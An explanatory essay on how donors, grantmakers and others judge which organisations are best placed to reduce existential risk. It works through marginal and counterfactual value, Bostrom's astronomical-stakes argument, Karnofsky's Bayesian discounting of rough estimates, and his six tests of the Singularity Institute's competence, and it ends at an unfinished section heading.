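# Choosing which organisations are best placed to reduce existential risk

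## What does it mean for an organisation to be best placed to reduce existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could contain. The usual candidates are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An organisation is best placed to reduce such a risk if the next unit of money, staff or authority would reduce the risk more there than anywhere else its holder could put it. An obscure office in a ministry can therefore be better placed than a much-admired institute where extra support would change little.

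The definition of existential risk is not fully settled. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that it is an open question whether the relevant loss is one of expected value or of potential. Much of the literature also uses a wider term, global catastrophic risk, which on its stricter definitions covers disasters that could kill a large part of humanity or disrupt industrial civilisation, including those from which the survivors would recover. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the charity evaluator GiveWell that most global catastrophic risks are much more likely to cause severe harm than to end civilisation permanently (*A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013). Donors need to know which kind of risk they are paying to reduce, since an organisation that is effective against ordinary epidemics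 may do little about the rare one from which humanity would never recover.

There are at least two reasons to work on reducing existential risk, but neither shows which organisation is best placed to do it. People who give the risk great weight usually start from how much would be lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Some philosophers disagree because they don't think it is bad if future people never exist. A more modest reason doesn't depend on any view about the distant future. Governments and companies may have too little incentive to deal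 with uncertain, improbable risks that would harm everybody, so donors may find useful work that others have left undone.

### The candidates and the people who choose

An established institute is a research body with several years of output and a standing staff, often inside a university. One example in 2013 was the UPMC Center for Health Security, a think tank on catastrophic biological threats, which Barrett, Baum and colleagues (2013) included in a directory for their own small think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A new body is one that its founders have recently set up, or soon will, to do work they think is missing. LawZero, which develops safe-by-design AI on lines set out by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was founded in 2025 and had about ten staff that year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The last kind, an organisation with another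 purpose, is an agency, company, university or charity that was not set up to reduce existential risk but may affect it. A clear example is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages and secures the United States' nuclear weapons.

The boundaries between these kinds of organisation are not sharp. New organisations become established ones. In September 2013 the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had a board, one employee shared with Oxford, and some grant applications, and it is now more than ten years old. Companies that build AI have another purpose, but some employ teams who work full-time on making it safe. An organisation can also work on a catastrophic risk without thinking of it as one. Armstrong (2014), in *Organisations working on multiple global catastrophic risks*, gave the example of the World Health Organization, which works to prevent pandemics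 as part of its ordinary remit. He found that organisations covering several such risks were rarer, partly because they first need the concept of a global catastrophic risk.

Which organisation is best placed depends as much on who is choosing as on the candidates. A small donor has a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and little time to investigate, so they rely on other people's judgement. Shulman suggested in 2013 that many people who cared about the long-run future had not yet engaged in the field because they had no recommendations they trusted. A foundation employs grantmakers, who decide which organisations receive its money and can interview staff and read unpublished plans. Its grants may also be large enough to change what the recipient does, for better or worse. By Shulman's account, the Future of Humanity Institute won academic grants reliably enough to survive, but the grants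 often pulled its work away from its own agenda and towards the funders' interests.

A founder's choice is different because one of the options is an organisation that does not exist yet. In *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, a set of slides from about 2014, Krakovna reviewed the four main dedicated organisations and then asked where a group of would-be founders could fit in. She proposed a hub on the American East Coast that would do advocacy and conferences as well as research. Job-seekers contribute years of work rather than money. Pham, Andréoletti and colleagues built the database described in *Announcing biosecurity.world* for people who want to see what each biosecurity organisation does and where they could help. Governments have authority as well as money, and can give a task to an existing agency or create a new one.

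Each of these people compares a candidate with a different set of organisations, called a comparison class. The National Nuclear Security Administration does not belong in a small donor's class, because a private gift to it would achieve nothing, but it may be the top choice for an American official or a physicist looking for work. Which organisation is best placed therefore depends on who is choosing and what they have to give.

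### What the chooser has to compare

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from an organisation's activities to a lower risk. *Theory of Change, Monitoring, and Evaluation* (2020), a guide for donors, sensibly points out that an organisation need not use the term, as long as it is clear about its goals and can explain how its activities are likely to achieve them. In 2013, for instance, the B612 Foundation was planning to launch a privately funded space mission to study the risk of asteroid collisions. The mission might lower the risk by improving estimates of the orbits of dangerous objects, which could give a space agency enough warning to deflect one. The last step depends on someone else, which is common, and such steps are often the weakest in the chain.

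A track record is what an organisation and its staff have already achieved, used as evidence of what they will achieve. If a health ministry has adopted an institute's advice on pandemics three times, that is some reason to expect the ministry to listen again.

An organisation's past results show the average effect of all the support it has received. Someone choosing an organisation to support needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference the next unit of support would make. Shulman's example was nuclear weapons, where governments already spent billions of dollars a year, so an extra million might well do less than the average million had done. The chooser also needs to know the counterfactual share, which is the part of a result that would not have happened without the support. If a conference would have gone ahead at half its size without a donor's gift, the donor can claim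 credit for only the other half.

Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation could use before further funding would achieve much less. An organisation can have many good applicants and still have little room for more funding, because nobody has time to supervise new hires. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for work on AI safety (the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm), interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones was holding organisations back.

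The last consideration is downside risk, which is how likely an organisation is to increase the risk it means to reduce, and by how much. Shulman thought that some nuclear weapons policies then under consideration could backfire and make nuclear war or proliferation more likely. He saw no such danger with asteroids, because bad policy does not make an impact more likely and scaling up known methods had been productive. Choosing who should work on nuclear weapons therefore calls for more caution than choosing who should work on asteroids, regardless of how large each risk is.

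### Why the best past results may not win the next dollar

To see how these quantities interact, suppose a donor has $100,000 and wants to fund as many useful studies as possible on how to stop engineered pandemics. Useful studies stand in for reduced risk, which nobody can count. The donor is choosing between an established institute and an organisation founded two years ago.

| | Established institute | New body |
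|---|---|---|
| Spending so far | $2,000,000 | $240,000 |
| Useful studies so far | 40 | 3 |
| Average cost of a study | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Extra studies from the next $100,000, if all goes well | 1 | 1.25 |
| Chance of surviving to finish them | 100% | 80% |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 100% |
| Expected studies due to the donor | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The institute has a much better record than the new organisation, with more studies and a lower cost for each. But its senior researchers already supervise as many people as they can, so the next $100,000 would buy one study there, rather than the two its average suggests. If the donor does not give, a foundation would also cover half of the sum with money it would otherwise leave in the bank. The donor's money would therefore do twice as much at the new organisation, even though extra funding there would achieve no more than its mediocre average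 and it has a one in five chance of closing before it finishes anything.

The value of the gift is *m* × *c* − *p* × *h*, where *m* is the expected number of extra results, *c* is the counterfactual share, *p* is the probability of doing harm, and *h* is the size of that harm in the same units. The table leaves out *p* and *h*. Suppose the new body, being inexperienced, has a one in ten chance of publishing something dangerous that undoes as much good as five studies do. The value of a gift to it falls to 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, level with the institute. If the foundation then loses interest, the institute's counterfactual share rises to 100 per cent, the value of a gift to it rises to 1.0, and it becomes the better choice, although neither organisation has changed.

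The track record still matters because it is usually the main evidence for *m*. But in real cases, every entry below the third row is a guess. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in its 2014 review of organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general that it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce risk, or of the existing organisations' track records.

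### From a handful of organisations to more than a hundred

In 2010 hardly anyone had to make this comparison, because few organisations worked on existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first of three waves in the study of existential risk to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

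The number of organisations working on existential risk by 2013 depends on what one counts. Shulman named five that explicitly identified as working on it. A few months later, Open Philanthropy's review found seven that worked on global catastrophic risks as a whole. The two largest, the Oxford institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had about $1.1 million a year, and the Oxford budget supported the equivalent of twelve full-time staff. Armstrong's list of bodies concerned with several such risks had 19 entries. The directory by Barrett and colleagues had 131, up from 117 seven months before, but it included any organisation that did some work on a catastrophic risk, such as the Department of Defense and the Brookings think tank. Almost all the organisations beyond Shulman's five had another purpose.

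Turchin observed that several of the dedicated organisations had similar stated goals, and that the small ones sought to work with the two large ones and tended to ignore each other. These observations appear in *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, published a year or more after these lists.

Most of the measured growth since then has been in AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (corrected that September) lists 67 active organisations doing technical research, with about 600 full-time staff, and 49 doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, with about 500. At least five, including OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, are on both lists, so there are about 110 separate organisations. The number of technical organisations has grown by about 24 per cent a year, with most of the increase after 2020. Some organisations have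 closed, including the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

The orders of magnitude are probably right, but the details are uncertain. The analyst estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made "an intuitive guess". The growth curve assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff, which inflates the figures for early years. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 objected to the figure of about 50 people for that year and suggested 30 at most, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. Part of the rise from 400 people across the whole field, estimated in 2022, to 1,100 comes from a longer list of organisations rather than new hiring. The count can also be too low, because it can miss people who spend only part of their time on safety.

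Other risks have their own lists. The biosecurity database had about 120 organisations at launch, with a heavy bias towards the United States and, to a lesser extent, Europe.

Not every organisation added to a list gives the chooser another real option. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) describes the difficulties a contractor for MATS Research met in the spring of 2026 while spending several weeks trying to find every organisation in AI safety. The same person might hold a senior position at four organisations. An incubator for young researchers might devote 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI and the rest to climate, health and biosecurity. Many websites consisted of a statement of the problem's importance, a call to action and a contact address, with no sign of any work since.

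## Do enormous stakes by themselves justify supporting an existential-risk organisation?

Nick Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first starts from the number of people who could live if humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he assumed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still thought safety mattered more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can probably change the date of settlement by decades at most. Whether settlement happens therefore matters far more than when. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

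Ten years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives.

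He also gave a larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which counts minds running on computers. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and valued a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ at 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying his own figures gives 10³⁰. The discrepancy of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change his conclusion, which should make a donor uneasy about how little the other numbers matter once the stakes are this large.

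The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom thought these assumptions could be relaxed a good deal. Yudkowsky, for instance, said in a 2014 conversation about existential risk with Muehlhauser and Karnofsky that he considered creating a life less good than saving one, but by less than a factor of ten.

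Dropping future people altogether does change the result. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction in 2003 would have cost six billion people about forty years each. The cut that was worth a hundred million lives is now worth sixty. Bostrom accepted that such a person should regard existential risk as very important but not as overriding everything else, and that where to focus would then depend on where they were best placed to contribute. (He added that the stakes rise again if people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, though speed then matters as well as safety.)

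### The premises that the stakes do not supply

Suppose a donor accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about value. Let *V* be the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy, and *d* the amount by which a gift to organisation X reduces the probability of the catastrophe. The gift is worth *V* × *d*. Bostrom's argument is about *V*, and to get from there to supporting X the donor needs four more premises, all about *d*:

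1. X's work lowers the risk.
2. X would lower it further with the extra support.
3. The harm X might do is smaller, in expectation, than the benefit.
4. No other use of the same money, time or authority would do more.

A large *V* doesn't make any of these more likely to be true. It also multiplies harm as much as benefit, so the more a donor cares about extinction, the more reason they have to worry that a charity might cause it. In a discussion of the Singularity Institute under GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), one reader asked what would follow if a charity trying to prevent the end of life ended up causing it.

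When the donor is choosing between two organisations that work on existential risk, *V* cancels out. If a gift to the first would reduce the risk by *d*₁ and the same gift to the second would reduce it by *d*₂, the first gift is *d*₁/*d*₂ times as valuable as the second, however many people might live in the future.

The hardest question is sometimes whether an organisation can lower the risk at all. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made this point about biological warfare in the comments on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He thought the potential danger was enormous, and that countering it would obviously be worthwhile if anyone understood the future threat well enough to do so. He doubted whether anyone yet did, and whether private donors could help.

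An extra donation may also do little to reduce the risk, however large the stakes. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, reported in January 2012 that the Singularity Institute had first implied it had no room for more funding. He said its representatives later implied that it did have room, but had shown no interest in specifying how they would use the money.

In the 2010 discussion, Karnofsky had already granted that other charities would find it hard to match even a relatively small reduction in existential risk. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between that claim and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. He was bothered that most of the arguments he heard would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. If an argument for supporting an organisation would work just as well for another with the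 same mission and an incompetent staff, it supports the mission but doesn't show that the organisation is a good one to support.

### Which organisations should X be compared with?

The same disagreement came up in 2012, after Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute that partly concerned its competence. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied. Karnofsky thought they believed it was enough to show that AI risk is overwhelmingly important and that the institute compared well with other organisations focused on it.

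He disagreed on three points. He rejected Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He thought Muehlhauser, in arguing for putting AI first, showed how good solving the problem would be but left out how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also thought the institute should have to compete with every organisation that asks for donations.

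His reading of the other two was roughly right but missed a condition. Muehlhauser addressed his case to people who would conclude, on reflection, that reducing existential risk was the most valuable thing they could do. He said the question for them was which of the charities reducing that risk to support. He compared the institute mainly with the Future of Humanity Institute and named projects that he thought the institute, being more flexible, could do better. Yudkowsky agreed that the key claim was that the institute reduced existential risk most efficiently, and said he would leave comparisons with charities outside the field to others.

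They had skipped the wider comparison when addressing donors who had already made it, which doesn't mean they thought it unnecessary. They also sometimes considered organisations outside the narrow class. Yudkowsky told readers who were unconvinced by his research to consider funding the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. Muehlhauser said that if someone founded a more effective and equally flexible organisation, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and its best people.

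Muehlhauser's approach can help someone who has already decided to spend money on AI risk choose where to give it, but it can't show that they should spend it. Suppose only two organisations work on some risk, and a gift of $100,000 would achieve nothing at one and make matters slightly worse at the other. The first is the better choice, but it still deserves no money. By Muehlhauser's own count, only two organisations were working most directly on AI risk in 2012, so ranking first was weak evidence that an organisation deserved funding.

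Karnofsky's wider class prevents this mistake because it includes charities that certainly do some good. However, he wanted to compare how impressive the organisations were overall, whereas the donor wants to reduce the risk of extinction. A very well run opera house could be more impressive than the institute without making extinction any less likely, so general excellence matters here only as evidence about *d*. Karnofsky relied on it because a donor has less to check when an organisation's mission is to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, and so has to rely more on the quality of the team. With a narrower mission, such as working out one specific theory, the donor can find the organisation's rivals and check what it delivers.

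Karnofsky was right that the comparison class should contain everything the chooser could do with the resource. A donor can ignore most of those options only if they give great weight to future people and have good reason to think that *d* is not negligible, both of which Karnofsky doubted.

Agreeing about the stakes would also not have settled which organisations count as existential-risk organisations. In the 2014 conversation, Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the future was worth an astronomical number of lives. He drew a curve of human living standards and power over the environment that stayed flat for most of history and then rose steeply. He argued that anything that disrupted this rise might prevent that future. He therefore saw little point in separating existential risks sharply from other global catastrophes, and was interested in geoengineering (deliberate intervention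 in the climate) in case climate change turned out much worse than expected.

Yudkowsky answered that an event with a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects is ninety times as important as one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought nobody could estimate the chances well enough to use it. They also differed about what was likely to decide the future. Yudkowsky expected something discontinuous, such as AI that improves itself, and thought Karnofsky was picturing present trends continuing. Two donors could therefore value the future equally and still disagree about whether a geoengineering research group was a serious candidate for funding.

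### How much to believe a very large estimate

Karnofsky's doubts about *d* rest partly on a statistical argument he set out in GiveWell's 2011 post. He objected to multiplying several rough guesses, treating the product as the expected value of a donation, and giving to whichever option comes top. In his simplest counterexample, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and hardly anyone would trust the three reviews more.

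The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. If we treat the restaurants the same way, the new one scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Donors have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used a version in which uncertainty takes its place, with the mathematics worked out by Amodei. The donor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how much good an option of this kind does before anyone has estimated this one. Say the prior is normal (bell-shaped), with mean *m* and variance *P*. (The letter *m* here is the average of the prior, not the number of extra results as in the earlier formula.) The donor then gets an estimate *x*, whose error is also normal and has variance *E*. Their expectation after combining the two is

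posterior mean = (*P*·*x* + *E*·*m*) / (*P* + *E*).

The more uncertain the estimate, the closer the posterior mean stays to *m*. Let *m* = 1 and *P* = 1, so that a typical option is worth one unit. Suppose an organisation's supporters estimate its value at *E* = 100, with a standard deviation of 10 for the error. The posterior mean is (100 + 100)/101, or about 1.98. If they instead claim 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, it is (1,000 + 10,000)/10,001, or about 1.10, so the donor should expect less from the organisation even though the claim is ten times larger.

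This correction applies even if the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. Very good options are rare, so a very high estimate is more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large error than from a very good option measured correctly. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord of the effective-giving group Giving What We Can compared this to an IQ test. Someone who scores 150 on one test should expect a lower score on the next.

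Choosing between organisations makes the problem worse, because whoever picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that this "optimizer's curse" can also affect informal judgements about funding, and mentions that Muehlhauser, by then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had written about how to beat it. People therefore agreed that some correction was needed but disagreed about its size.

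### Heavy tails

The figure of 1.98 should look suspicious. A donor who believes it must think the estimate of 100 was wrong by almost ten of its own standard deviations, which is extremely unlikely. The donor accepts this only because a normal prior makes a true value near 100 even less likely.

Carl Shulman criticised the prior in November 2011, in the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Under a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, and only one in hundreds of billions would be more than seven above. No evidence could convince someone who held this prior that a charity was a hundred times as good as one at the 90th percentile. Yet smallpox vaccination and the crop research behind the Green Revolution probably did that much good.

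Shulman also gave an example from existential risk. Astronomers had found and tracked 90 per cent of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a long future, that was an extraordinarily good use of money. A donor who is certain that no charity can be that effective must therefore conclude that humanity has no long future. Shulman called this inference the "Charity Doomsday Argument", and he did not think that anyone should predict doom from their intuitions about charities.

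A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to extreme values. The table compares the normal prior above with a power-law prior that also has a mean of 1. Under the power-law prior, options that are ten times as good are a hundred times as rare, and about one option in 40,000 is worth 100 or more.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Expected value, normal prior | Expected value, heavy-tailed prior |
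|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | about 97 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.10 | about 970 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 | about 1 |

The first three rows support Shulman. If the error is only a tenth of the estimate, a donor with a heavy-tailed prior can take an enormous claim almost at face value. But the last row supports Karnofsky, because when the error is as large as the estimate, the donor should more or less ignore the claim under either prior.

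Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior wasn't reasonable for something like lives saved, but thought one could defend a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least a given amount of good falls faster than the amount rises. If it does, very rough claims of enormous value should count for little. He expected this to hold for any reasonable prior but said he hadn't proved it.

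Karnofsky's stronger claim, that a larger estimate can imply a lower expected value than a smaller one, depends on how quickly the error grows with the estimate. In the GiveWell model, with a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, an estimate of *X* with an error as large as *X* has an expected value of *X*/(*X*² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 and then falls. Ord doubted that errors grow so quickly and suggested, for example, the square root of *X*. The expected value would then be *X*/(*X* + 1), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true figure is nothing special stays about the same however high the estimate goes, which is what his assumption implies. Ord's alternative makes little practical difference to a donor, because under it a rough estimate of a million is still worth hardly more than a rough estimate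 of a hundred.

Better evidence makes much more difference. If four equally rough, independent estimates agree, the highest possible expected value in Karnofsky's model doubles from 0.5 to 1. The estimates must be independent because four calculations that start from the same guess about when advanced AI will arrive are closer to one estimate than to four.

Heavy tails strengthen the case for some existential-risk organisations much more than for others. An asteroid survey can count the objects it has found and estimate how many remain, so its supporters can put reasonable limits on their error. In 2012 nobody could have estimated how much a donation to the Singularity Institute would change the risk from AI, even to within a factor of a thousand.

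Shrinking an estimate also moves it towards the average of some reference class. If the donor counts future people and starts from past efforts against extinction risks, including the asteroid surveys, that average could be very high. If they start from all charities, it will be lower. The formula doesn't determine which comparison class to use, so that dispute remains. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in the 2011 discussion, accepted the qualitative points but remained very sceptical that they could make existential-risk work less cost-effective than health charities in poor countries.

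People also disagree about what to do with the corrected number. Ord thought that donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value, as long as they calculated it properly. Amodei replied that the calculation is usually too hard to do explicitly, and that it is often better to think about incentives or social stability than about probabilities and payoffs. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even after adjusting its probability. One reader objected that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, which intuition is bad at noticing. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the calculation down even if the result does not decide the matter.

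### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you pay. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to give paying the higher expected value. Anyone who naively maximises expected value can therefore be exploited by people who make extravagant claims, and critics suspect that appeals for existential-risk charities work in the same way.

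Karnofsky's model blocks the mugging, because a threat of size *X* with an equally large error is worth less than 1/*X*. But in the 2010 discussion he said that low probabilities were not a problem in themselves, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to being asked to act on a probability he could not estimate at all, supported by a story with no serious evidence. He felt that way about the charities he had looked at, and could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any particular threshold.

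Defenders of these charities mostly answer that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. Bostrom reports that estimates of total existential risk this century are typically 10 to 20 per cent, although he warns that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. One donor is unlikely to make the difference, but this is true of many worthwhile joint efforts. Beckstead's example was voting. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. A lifetime of donations with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion, and he found it plausible that effective donations could do at least that.

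The analogy shows that it can be reasonable to act on small probabilities, but not that the donations are a good use of money. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving the seven billion people then alive amounts to seven lives saved in expectation. Another reader gave GiveWell's 2011 standard for health charities as less than $1,000 per life saved, so $7,000 would have saved as many people already alive, and a lifetime's donations could easily have saved more. The case for donating to reduce existential risk therefore depends on either counting future generations or having a *d* larger than one in a billion.

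Beckstead also argued that people can be confident that a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to boom in thirty years, but he would put it at one in a thousand or more. This reasoning works well for the risks themselves, but a minimum probability for an engineered pandemic doesn't establish a minimum probability that a particular institute will prevent one.

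*A response to Matthews on AI risk* runs into the same difficulty. The journalist Dylan Matthews had argued that nobody could tell whether the chance of success in AI safety was nearer 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. The reply was that people who are deeply uncertain about his claims should guess closer to 50 per cent, and that if the chance of success is decent, the case for AI safety doesn't need to rest on Pascal's mugging. Even odds may be a sensible starting point for a general question, such as whether AI could be catastrophic, but they would be a ridiculous one for whether the next $100,000 given to organisation X will prevent the catastrophe.

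To illustrate the defenders' case, suppose that the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 would together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point over ten years. Each year of one person's work would then reduce the risk by about one in a million, equivalent in expectation to saving about 7,000 of the eight billion people alive today. That probability is far higher than those in Pascal's mugging, and the calculation ignores future generations. But the estimate is an average, and the next person X hires might achieve a hundredth as much or make things worse. The one percentage point is also invented, and a donor would have to replace it with evidence about X's own work to justify a gift to X.

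## What shows that an organisation is competent when its results cannot be observed?

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that an organisation prevented. Suppose a pandemic that ends civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and an excellent institute cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without one is then about 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the institute did nothing. A decade without a pandemic of this kind is therefore almost no evidence that the institute achieved anything. Evaluators can count papers, trained researchers and new laws, but they have to guess how much any of these lowers the risk, so they look for indirect signs that the people doing the work are good at it.

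Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute contains an unusually frank list of signs for judging an organisation's competence. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reproduces the part about the organisation itself. He wrote that he had to put heavy weight on the staff's general competence because the institute's mission was not to repeat things that had worked before. He used only public information, and he said what would change his mind about several of his complaints.

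### Six tests of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky began with the quality of the institute's arguments. He had read a very large part of its public writing without finding a clear response to any of his three main objections to its plans. He thought this counted against its competence, since one of its major goals was to make people aware of the risks from AI. Muehlhauser partly agreed, admitting that the arguments were often vague, but said that writing up hundreds of arguments and replies precisely takes a lot of money and time.

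This test is fair to an organisation whose job includes persuading people, but less fair to one that builds equipment for detecting new diseases. It also depends on the evaluator being right about the subject. For example, one of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would suggest plans to a human user, in favour of "agents" that act by themselves. He later doubted that this distinction was important.

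Karnofsky also thought that if the institute had argued such momentous claims well, it ought to have won over more impressive people. In a 2011 interview, now on Open Philanthropy's website, its representatives had pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, found nobody, and become a donor. An endorsement is weak evidence unless the endorser says what they are endorsing. Karnofsky had seen no public statement from Thiel, or from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he thought they might support it because they liked its annual conference.

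Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had few impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and discussed the work of researchers associated with the institute.

How much a donor should infer from a lack of expert endorsements depends on how many experts have studied the institute's ideas. Suppose a donor starts with even odds that the ideas are sound. When many experts have studied them, the chance that none endorses them might be 20 per cent if the ideas are sound and 90 per cent if they are not. The lack of endorsements should then lower the donor's probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 per cent. When hardly any expert has studied them, the chances might be 95 and 99 per cent, and the donor's probability should fall only to 49 per cent. In 2012 Karnofsky thought the experts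 probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to give. He later concluded that most of them had never thought much about the question.

Another complaint was that the institute avoided feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. Karnofsky thought it could have tested itself by developing harmless innovations that outsiders would recognise, ideally ones that would sell. Its stated goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would mostly be a distraction, and that forecasts about the next thirty years cannot give quick feedback, but he accepted that the institute should test itself wherever it could. He also acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute faced the same difficulty and had more achievements that outsiders recognised, which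 rather weakens the excuse.

The Singularity Institute did compare its progress with its August 2011 strategic plan. In *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), staff marked public-facing research, outreach and fundraising, and organisational effectiveness as achieved. But staff who assess their own work are unlikely to conclude that they failed at "improved organizational effectiveness". An institute may also get feedback that helps it raise more money every year but doesn't show whether its research is useful.

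Karnofsky then questioned the institute's confidence in its own judgement. Many of its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, and he had seen no compelling evidence for this. He enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays about rationality, but he thought they were no better evidence of Yudkowsky's rationality than good essays about basketball would be of their writer's ability to play. He would have been more persuaded by successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He worried that staff blamed disagreement on other people's irrationality, and that they hired and listened to people who already shared their assumptions.

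Muehlhauser thought the staff were more rational than most people but that they, including him, had often overestimated themselves. He did not accept worldly success as a good measure of rationality, because psychologists had found that rationality only weakly predicts it. Karnofsky maintained that rationality strongly predicts success among people who start with similar advantages. Even if he was right, success in one field may be weak evidence of good judgement in another. For example, a researcher can win prizes in machine learning without having thought much about what AI will do in thirty years.

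The fifth test was whether the institute's activities fitted its goals. It wanted to build "Friendly" AI, meaning advanced AI that is safe and beneficial, or to develop a theory that would help others build it. Yet its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was apparently planning to write popular books. Muehlhauser replied that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and very able mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had neither, he said, so it had to build a movement first.

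That is a reasonable answer, but almost any activity can be described as groundwork for something else. A donor should ask when the groundwork will be finished and what will follow. In this case the answer was good, because the institute moved to full-time technical research the following year.

Karnofsky's last test was financial control. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget. He considered this a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and was dissatisfied with the institute's public explanation. *SIAI*, an outside examination of the institute's tax filings, also found the theft and noted that the institute was seeking restitution. It found too that the opening balance in the 2006 filing was $70,179 lower than it should have been, apparently because of a bookkeeping error, with no money missing.

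A supporter of the institute explained that only one contractor had had the relevant access to its accounts. Financial controls were the easiest of the six tests to apply, since the facts were public and judging them required no understanding of AI. But bad controls are mainly a reason to doubt that a donation will reach the researchers, because a competent research group can be robbed and a group with honest accounts can still have incorrect theories.

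### What the institute admitted and changed

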